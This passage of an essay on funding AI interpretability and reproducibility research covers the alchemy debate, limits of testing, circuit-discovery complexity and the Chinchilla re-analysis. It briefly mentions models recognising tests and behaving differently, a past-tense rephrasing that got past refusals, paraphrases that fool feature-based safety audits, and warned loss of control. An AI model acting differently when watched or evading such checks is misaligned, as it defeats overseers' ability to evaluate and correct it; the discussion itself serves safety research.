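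Some proponents want to speed up the research. IAPS, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, supports a research consortium with quick, flexible funding. NDIF also saves researchers the work of setting up a large model. Biecek and colleagues add that good findings last longer than the models they come from. Induction heads, which researchers described in GPT-2, still help to explain GPT-4, whereas the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 no longer matter. If that is typical, slow research can still be useful when it arrives, though not for a decision that a company has to make next month.

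Finally, a protected budget can continue after it stops being useful, because it creates jobs and institutes, and the people in them have good reason to defend it. Methods in this field also change quickly. If a government had founded a ten-year institute for sparse autoencoders in 2023, most of its budget would still have been unspent when DeepMind's team reported disappointing results with them. AI systems may also take over some of the research, a possibility the Federation of American Scientists itself raises.

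Funders can limit this risk by paying for results. IFP favours prizes because an agency can set an ambitious goal without losing much money if nobody reaches it. Schmidt Sciences has planned a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must use interpretability tools to detect deceptive behaviour they do not know about in advance. If the tools don't work, the competition should reveal that. Prizes are harder to design for basic research, because nobody can write winning criteria for an explanation that no one has thought of yet. IFP compares its proposed "grand challenge" to the Human Genome Project, but geneticists knew what a complete sequence would look like, whereas interpretability researchers do not agree on what would count as a complete explanation of a model.

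The case for protecting funding over the long term is stronger for shared facilities than for any particular method of studying models. Published findings remain available after a research grant ends, but a catalogue of models soon becomes out of date if nobody maintains it, and researchers cannot plan experiments around a computing service that may close next year.

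## The case that engineering and testing are enough

Who should pay for a science of AI matters only if the science is worth having, and some experienced researchers doubt that it is. Engineers have built very capable AI systems without a theory of how those systems work. Sceptics argue that engineers can continue without one, that a usable theory may not exist, that broad testing can make AI safe enough, or that AI systems will soon do the research themselves.

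### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. He told the audience that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. The post, written by a cryptography teacher, also compares alchemy to the codes people used before Claude Shannon and others developed a theory of cryptography.

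One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. It worked, but nobody could properly explain why. He also gave examples of how fragile training can be. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total very slightly. In two reported cases, this was enough for training to produce very different weights.

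Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, thought the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the computer preceded computer science. He thought this was because theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance, so someone has to build the thing first. He compared blaming engineers for the missing theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later analysed it.

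LeCun also pointed to his own field, machine learning, where researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer. They preferred methods that came with proofs, and LeCun compared them to someone who drops his keys in the dark and searches under the street light.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) replied for both speakers that they had mainly been asking for better experiments, not more theorems. He argued that physicists run controlled experiments until they can explain a puzzling system, whereas too many machine learning researchers tried things until a benchmark score went up. He and Rahimi did not want anyone to invent less. They also corrected another example of fragility, which was caused by an ordinary software bug, and explained that Rahimi had panicked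 on stage and skipped a sentence praising batch normalisation.

After that, little disagreement remained. LeCun also wanted better understanding, and was organising workshops to interest mathematicians in deep learning. His story about neural networks is a good argument against making engineers wait for a theory, but not a good one against paying other people to explain what the engineers have built.

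### Steam engines and aeroplanes

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Carnot published his analysis in 1824. Simon and colleagues use the same history to support their learning mechanics, because the engine gave physicists a reason to develop thermodynamics, which later explained far more than engines.

Thermodynamics also gave engineers something that tinkering could not. Carnot's analysis leads to an upper limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

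$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. If the steam is at 150 °C (423 K) and the surroundings are at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is 1 − 293/423, or about 31%. An engineer whose engine already reaches 28% knows from this limit that better valves will gain very little and that hotter steam might gain more, which a century of trying different valves would not have proved.

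Both sides also cite the aeroplane. LeCun lists it among the inventions that came before their theory, while Biderman and colleagues use it to show why theory is needed. The Wright brothers do not fit either account very well. They flew without a full theory, but their wind-tunnel measurements were much closer to what Recht was asking for than to trying to raise a benchmark score.

It is also easy to pick historical examples to support either side. LeCun lists only inventions that worked. Biderman and colleagues choose medicine before the germ theory of disease, when doctors kept adjusting their treatments without knowing what caused the illness. In 1780, engineers and doctors were both working ahead of theory, but only the engineers were getting good results.

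I think the difference lies partly in how easily people can see a failure.

When a steam engine fails, it stops or bursts, so its maker finds out. A bad treatment can look successful because many patients recover anyway. AI models can fail in either way. Anyone can see when a program crashes, but the chest X-ray models that relied on hospital-specific marks had excellent scores.

### Whether there is a compact theory to find

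The record so far gives little support to LeCun's assumption that theory would eventually catch up. Theorists have studied neural networks since the mid-twentieth century. They first asked what simple networks could represent, and later when a system trained on a limited number of examples would cope with new ones. They found clean answers for simple models. But as large networks became useful, they turned out to handle new data better than the classical guarantees could explain.

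Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have given theorists many more regularities to measure, that physicists and neuroscientists have joined the work, and that major sciences usually take decades. The last point is weak, because hopeless projects can take decades too. Their better answer is that theories of small parts are already useful. For example, engineers can transfer a learning rate from a small model to a large one, although nobody has a theory of the whole model.

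*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues against trying to explain models through their neurons and circuits. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Models also often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components reveal little.

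They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to use is unlikely to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which is where many of the dangers are.

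The argument about length applies to complete explanations, but most explanations are partial. A doctor can explain a fever without describing the rest of the patient. The sentence "Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, then naming Austin" is informative, even though it would not help anyone rebuild the model.

The weather example also supports the other side. Forecasters ignore molecules but use equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and Simon and colleagues are looking for equations at a similar level. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want high-level research. They favour representation engineering, a method of finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening them, for example to make a model more honest. They would move money away from circuits but still spend some of it on looking inside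 models.

They also point to the track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model, barely changed in one test when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, and the parts they identified performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that a decade of work has produced roughly nothing.

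That was too harsh even in May 2025, given what researchers knew about induction heads, but reviews published since then support a milder version. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the evidence is strongest for narrow behaviours and sees a substantial gap between explaining GPT-2 Small and explaining deception in a frontier model. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, but a deception might run over several pages.

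Later evidence also supports the worry about unusual cases. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open-weight models. In their example, a safety auditor reads the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen and sees that the request is dangerous. When the wording changes slightly, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

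To measure this, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{features in both lists}}{\text{features in either list}}$$

If two lists of 20 features share 10, they contain 30 different features in all, and $J$ is 0.33. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym brought $J$ down to 0.27, so about eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, about two did. The autoencoder for the larger Gemma 2 2B did better, keeping about 15 features after a synonym change and 10 after a rewrite. Some of these changes are probably real changes in the model's computation, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes, but an auditor would still have trouble relying on the features.

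A network may also have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on tiny networks that had learned simple logical rules, in which several circuits and interpretations fitted the same network perfectly. For example, a network that computes "one or the other, but not both" could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check for "first without second" and "second without first". Both methods always give the same answers. If a researcher's tests cannot distinguish between two such explanations, a funder should be wary of any claim to have found the mechanism.

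### The difficulty of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives the sceptics a more formal argument. It examines how much computation is needed to find a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of network that also forms part of every transformer. One of the problems it studies is finding a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are switched off.

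A program could try every set of neurons, but a network with only 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly for every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and there is no efficient way to guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, rather than on one given input, is harder still. This may partly explain why some circuits look right in the researchers' tests and then fail elsewhere.

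However, these results are about the worst case. Finding the best way to load a lorry can also be NP-hard, but people still find workable ways to do it. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may contain many unnecessary neurons but is fast to find. A program switches off one neuron after another until the output changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form a circuit that gives the right output, and this circuit needs the last neuron switched off. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method gives interesting results because it solves an easier problem of this kind. They say their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

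Such barriers also depend on unproven assumptions. In October 2026, as *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions in passing, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. NP-hardness does not depend on this hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. But many experts had relied on the hypothesis for years and it turned out to be false, so a funder should not treat the hardness of finding circuits as settled.

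### Testing instead of understanding

Regulators approve medicines that succeed in trials even when nobody knows how they work, and developers could treat AI the same way. Running a sufficiently complex system may even be the quickest way to find out what it will do. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding if developers set safety objectives and directly assess whether a model meets them.

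Critics of testing often cite tests that were too narrow. Biecek and colleagues contrast claims that language models could pass the bar exam with a study in which Dahl and colleagues asked models checkable questions about federal court cases. ChatGPT-4 invented material in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. This shows that the exam was a poor guide to legal work. But Dahl and colleagues found the problem by asking better questions, without looking inside either model, so the example is just as good an argument for more testing.

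Even very broad testing has trouble with rare failures. If a model fails on a proportion $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent tests find no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who find none can be 95% confident only that

$$p < \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about three in a million. According to Biecek and colleagues, ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion requests a day, so that rate would mean 7,500 failures a day. To show that there is less than one failure a day, testers would need to run about 7.5 billion tests without a failure, which is as many requests as ChatGPT handles in three days. These failures would hardly matter if they were wrong restaurant recommendations, but they would matter if they helped someone make a biological weapon.

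The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users will do. Nobody can draw a random sample from conditions that have not arisen yet. Developers could have tested whether a model refused dangerous requests phrased in the past tense, but somebody had to think of it first. It was easy to add the trick to the tests once users had found it.

Unlike a medicine in a trial, a model can also recognise that it is being tested. Activations in Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes did so without mentioning it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will produce more good behaviour, and developers will learn very little from them. In that case, examining the model's internals gives developers information that they cannot easily get from its outputs.

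That doesn't mean interpretability can replace the tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. Ladner and Althoff have tried to close a small part of it with formal verification, which covers a whole set of inputs at once. They take a sentence, draw a region around the numerical representations of all the synonyms of each word, and calculate an upper limit on how far an autoencoder's version of the activations could be from the real ones anywhere inside the region. An attack that finds a bad input can't provide that limit, because it shows only that the error can be at least as large as the one it found.

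Retraining an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce its certified maximum error cut that error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive every rewording in the set. The method also checks only one layer at a time, because it cannot yet handle a full model. Developers of frontier models therefore have to rely on testing for now. Explanations are still worth funding because they can suggest tests that nobody had thought of and show when a good result is misleading.

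### Leaving the research to AI

If AI systems will soon explain AI models better than people can, a government may waste money by training interpretability researchers today. Figures from late 2026 make this a serious possibility. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

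*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

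Earlier that month METR had also published a study of a single company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, reports the study's main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

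These figures describe AI research in general, and interpretability may be harder to automate than most of it. Reinforcement learning has made models very good at code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but an explanation of a model has no known correct answer to check it against. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also set tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

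But judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Programs already do some of the routine work in interpretability, such as labelling features and searching for circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that automated searches save labour, but that researchers still have to choose between methods that scale and methods that reliably identify causes. An agent that did the whole job would also have to pick a worthwhile question and recognise a bad explanation. Developers could train it to predict the effect of switching off part of a model, since a computer can check those predictions. But a false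 explanation can make the same predictions as the true one, and the agent would then have no reason to prefer the true one.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning on its own, and expected the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. That prediction is now less certain, given how much AI achieved in mathematics and computer science over the following months. Their stronger reply is that theory is already useful, and that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can read.

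Automation would also change what a funder has to pay for, but agents would still need computing power, and somebody would still have to decide which models they should study. If only the companies can run the best agents on the best models, outsiders may see even less than they do now. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. So although rapid automation is a good reason not to commit money to ten-year training programmes, it is a rather weak reason not to fund public research at all.

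### Explanations that nobody can follow

Suppose an AI system produced a ten-million-line explanation of a frontier model, and engineers could use it to predict and correct the model's behaviour. This would be excellent progress by the practical tests that Biderman and colleagues propose. But they object to predictors that explain nothing, and an explanation that no person can follow explains almost nothing to the people who use it.

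Mathematicians have been arguing about a similar case. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

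Mathematicians can be sure of a proof that nobody has understood, because a computer can check every step. Software can also check that an explanation of how a model works is consistent, but finding out whether it is true of the model takes experiments, which cover a limited number of inputs. That is enough for an engineer who only wants a faster training run. But a regulator who has to decide whether a model is safe would be trusting one AI system's account of another, with no independent understanding of where that account might be wrong.

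According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems build their successors, rare cases of misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. An explanation that people can't read would not help them notice this. People may be able to learn some of the concepts AI systems discover, as chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero, but extracting those concepts is itself interpretability work.

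## Whether the findings can be reproduced

Those who fund research on how AI models work need other researchers to be able to reproduce the results, but in machine learning they often can't. The causes range from missing files to the way computers round numbers. Most have known remedies, but few of these work on a model that a company keeps private.

### Three ways to check a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, calls a result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original researchers' code and data, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials it has developed independently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes these definitions. Some researchers use the two words the other way round. A result is robust if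 it survives changes that ought not to matter, such as a new seed or a rephrased prompt.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method makes a model 79% accurate at classifying satellite photographs. Another team can reproduce this result by running the original program, or replicate it by writing a new program from the paper's description. Running the original program takes less work but proves less, because if the program has a bug, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong number.

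Two teams can also disagree because they are asking different questions. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, the attempt to find the training texts most responsible for something a model does. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Others estimate how much each text influenced one particular finished model. Text has more influence if it comes late in training, so the two kinds of method can give different results for the same passage and both be correct.

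### Missing code and data

Machine learning researchers now release more of their code and data than their reputation suggests. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check what researchers had released with a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers the agent could fully verify, a third came with code, data and weights, and another 44% came with code and data but not weights. Only 13% lacked code. In most of the rest, something essential was unavailable or there was no experiment to repeat.

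But released code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). The system retrieved code for 87 of the papers, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It also reported 609 discrepancies, most often missing code or code that did something different from what the paper described. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 10% wrong or trivial, so most of the problems appear to be real.

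A mismatch between a paper and its code is especially harmful to a science of AI, because theorists may try to explain the results using a method that didn't produce them. For example, the loss function in the code may differ from the one in the paper.

Researchers who test commercial models release less of their code and data. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 studies of how well language models do software engineering tasks, all from two leading conferences in 2024. For 35 studies, the researchers had not provided their code or data, and for another 15 the material was too incomplete to use. Eight papers identified the model only by a name such as "ChatGPT".

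### Too few seeds and too few questions

In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different algorithms.

Even a reliable average can be misleading. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues which found that when models are close to acquiring an ability, training runs that differ only in their random choices fall into clusters that behave differently. If half the runs learn a grammatical rule and score 90%, while the others learn a shortcut and score 30%, the average is 60%, even though no run scores close to that.

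The number of runs that researchers need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose one training method scores $d$ points higher than another on average, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$ points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers must train each method roughly $k$ times, where

$$k = 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

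If $s$ and $d$ are both 1 point, researchers need 16 runs of each method. Olmo 3's makers estimated that one run cost $2.75 million, so all 32 would cost $88 million. For a difference of 2 points, the formula gives four runs of each method, though five or six would be safer because four give a poor estimate of how much the scores vary. Researchers who can afford only one run of each method cannot tell a small improvement from luck.

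It is much cheaper to compare two finished models, because that takes more test questions and no more training. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and the other 82%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of the first score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, so a gap of 2 points means little. If each model answered a separate random set of questions, the testers would need about 6,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

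Researchers can compare two models more reliably by giving both the same questions and counting only those that exactly one model gets right. Say the better model alone is right on 6% of questions and the weaker model alone on 4%. In a test of 2,000 questions, the expected split is 120 to 80, and a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. With 500 questions, the expected split is 30 to 20, and a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in five.

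Other researchers can make this comparison only if testers publish each model's answer to every question. Biecek and colleagues cite the OpenEval project, whose creators argue for releasing benchmark data in this form. But testing on more questions does not replace training with more seeds. A million questions could prove that one finished model is better than another, but not that its training method is better, since retraining with a new seed might reverse the order.

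### Prompt wording and scoring

Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, even though a person would barely notice most of these changes.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an answer. In 2023 Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on Meta's LLaMA 65B. The model scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. One of the higher-scoring programs took whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability, while the low-scoring program compared the probabilities of the full answers. Two laboratories that report MMLU scores may therefore have run different tests.

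A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on its successor. Ahmed and colleagues improved a model's summaries of computer code by adding automatically extracted facts about the code to the prompt. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment, possibly on a newer version of GPT-3.5, the extra facts still slightly improved the summaries of Java code but made those of Python and PHP code worse.

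### Models that change or disappear

Angermeir and colleagues had to write "possibly" because the original paper did not record which version of GPT-3.5 it used. Of the 18 studies that looked complete enough to repeat, ten had not specified the exact model version in their code.

Angermeir and colleagues also repeated a study by Pan and colleagues, which had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. They chose a version of GPT-4 and ran the experiment 15 times. The best run reached 56%. For programs written in Go, the original figure was 85.5% and the best new run reached 55%. A change of version may explain the gap, or the original experiment may have contained an error. It is very hard to find out which without a record of the version used originally.

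Recording which version of a model a study used does not help once the company has withdrawn that version. Ahmed and colleagues ran most of their study on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that part. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 studies. Angermeir and colleagues regard withdrawal as the only major obstacle specific to commercial language models, since missing files and clashing software versions are problems throughout computing.

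### Servers that give different answers to the same input

A chatbot's answers usually vary by design, because the service picks each token at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. Researchers can turn this off by setting a control called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

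The explanation begins with rounding, which Rahimi mentioned in his alchemy talk. Rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and the total of 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

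Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that the order in which numbers are added changes when the number of requests to the server changes. The programs that run language models normally add numbers in a fixed order if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. Engineers had often assumed that the order varied because a chip does many calculations at once and they finish at unpredictable times.

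A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing units can compute whole sums by itself, but when it is small, some units would otherwise be idle, so the program may split a long sum between several units and then add their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. A user cannot see or control how many other people are using the service.

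The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. A change in the last digit can then make the other token more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on which token it chose.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

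The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary settings produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new option produced only one in each test.

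Rounding also affects research on training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights. If they round differently, they compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer, so the model in effect learns from the answers of a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the engineers corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly.

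A researcher who runs a test only once or twice may not notice how much its results vary. Zhou and colleagues twice ran their experiments on finding security flaws in code. When Angermeir and colleagues ran one of those set-ups 30 times, its accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%, but its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82%.

### The Chinchilla re-analysis

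Some errors come from the analysis of the results, even in influential work. One example is the Chinchilla scaling law, which forecasts a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to work out how a laboratory should divide its computing budget between weights and text. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, trained models of different sizes on fixed budgets, and fitted their formula to the results. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, but the formula with its published constants gave about 70.

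Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper for the research group Epoch AI. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered what they could from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and the computing used to train it, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They obtained 245 of the more than 400 runs. They excluded five outliers, which were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

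| Constant | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| $E$, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$, which sets the penalty for limited weights | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $a$, how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $B$, which sets the penalty for limited text | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $b$, how fast that penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Only the changes in $E$ and $b$ are too large to attribute to chance. The change in $B$ looks the largest, but the data determine $B$ very imprecisely, with a standard error of 1,293.

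For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the new constants give

$$L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.97$$

This is close to the 1.94 that the published constants give, but the part of the loss due to limited text is 0.075 instead of 0.163. Halving that part would take less than seven times as much text, compared with about twelve times under the published constants. A laboratory could therefore forecast Chinchilla's loss quite well with either set of constants and still plan its next model badly.

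Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The first was that Hoffmann and colleagues printed $b$ as 0.28 in their paper, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the penalty for limited text about 13% too high. The second was that their program for finding the best constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed the averaging mistake.

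The original error bars should have been a warning. One exponent, calculated from $a$ and $b$, describes how fast the ideal model size grows with the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from their 240 runs. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original precision would take

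$$240 \times 50^2 = 600{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The same mistake explains the false precision. The team estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, but each refit stopped close to where it had started, so the results hardly differed.

With the corrected constants, the formula also recommends about 20 tokens per weight, which makes Chinchilla's practical advice more convincing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the advice robust to various changes in the analysis. The exact ratio is still uncertain for very large compute budgets, where the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight. The correction is a bigger problem for theorists who try to explain scaling laws, because some of them had relied on the published constants.

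### How often reproduction succeeds

Edward Raff published one of the best-known early surveys in 2019. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, he tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. Other surveys from that period attributed failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments.

By 2026 AI agents were doing this work on a much larger scale. In a 19-day event organised by Hugging Face, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that the agents verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim turned out to be false or disputed.

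SAI, a smaller group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the same conference from almost 24,000 submissions. It completed 105 full reproductions, and more than 80% of the paper's claims held up in only eight of them, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

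An agent can fail to reproduce a correct result through its own mistakes, so these figures do not mean that nine out of ten papers are wrong. RECLAIM gives a better idea of how often agents fail in this way. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one central result from each of 100 papers, picked the cheapest experiment that would support it, and fixed in advance what would count as success. Where researchers had released code, data and weights, the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the results. The best agent reproduced 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. The agents that failed had used only 29% of their computing budget on average. They had often written the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

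People's checks of the agents' work support the same conclusion. In the Hugging Face event, teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. But several researchers whose papers failed a check admitted the error and began to correct it. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and experiments that stopped too early to reveal a failure.

Only the software engineering study specifically examines research on language models, and in it people attempted the reproductions. Angermeir and colleagues could get only five of the 18 studies that looked complete to run. They partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. The sample is small and from a single field, and all 18 studies used OpenAI's models, so it would be unwise to apply the result to interpretability.

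AI agents are likely to get better at replicating research. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a model with 27 billion weights to replicate papers, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training. If replication becomes cheap, a funder could require it for every major result.

### Errors made when scientists use AI as a tool

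The phrase "reproducibility crisis in AI" often refers to problems in other sciences that use machine learning to make predictions, rather than in research on how AI models work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied these problems and found that the most common was data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. The model then scores well on the test but badly in real use.

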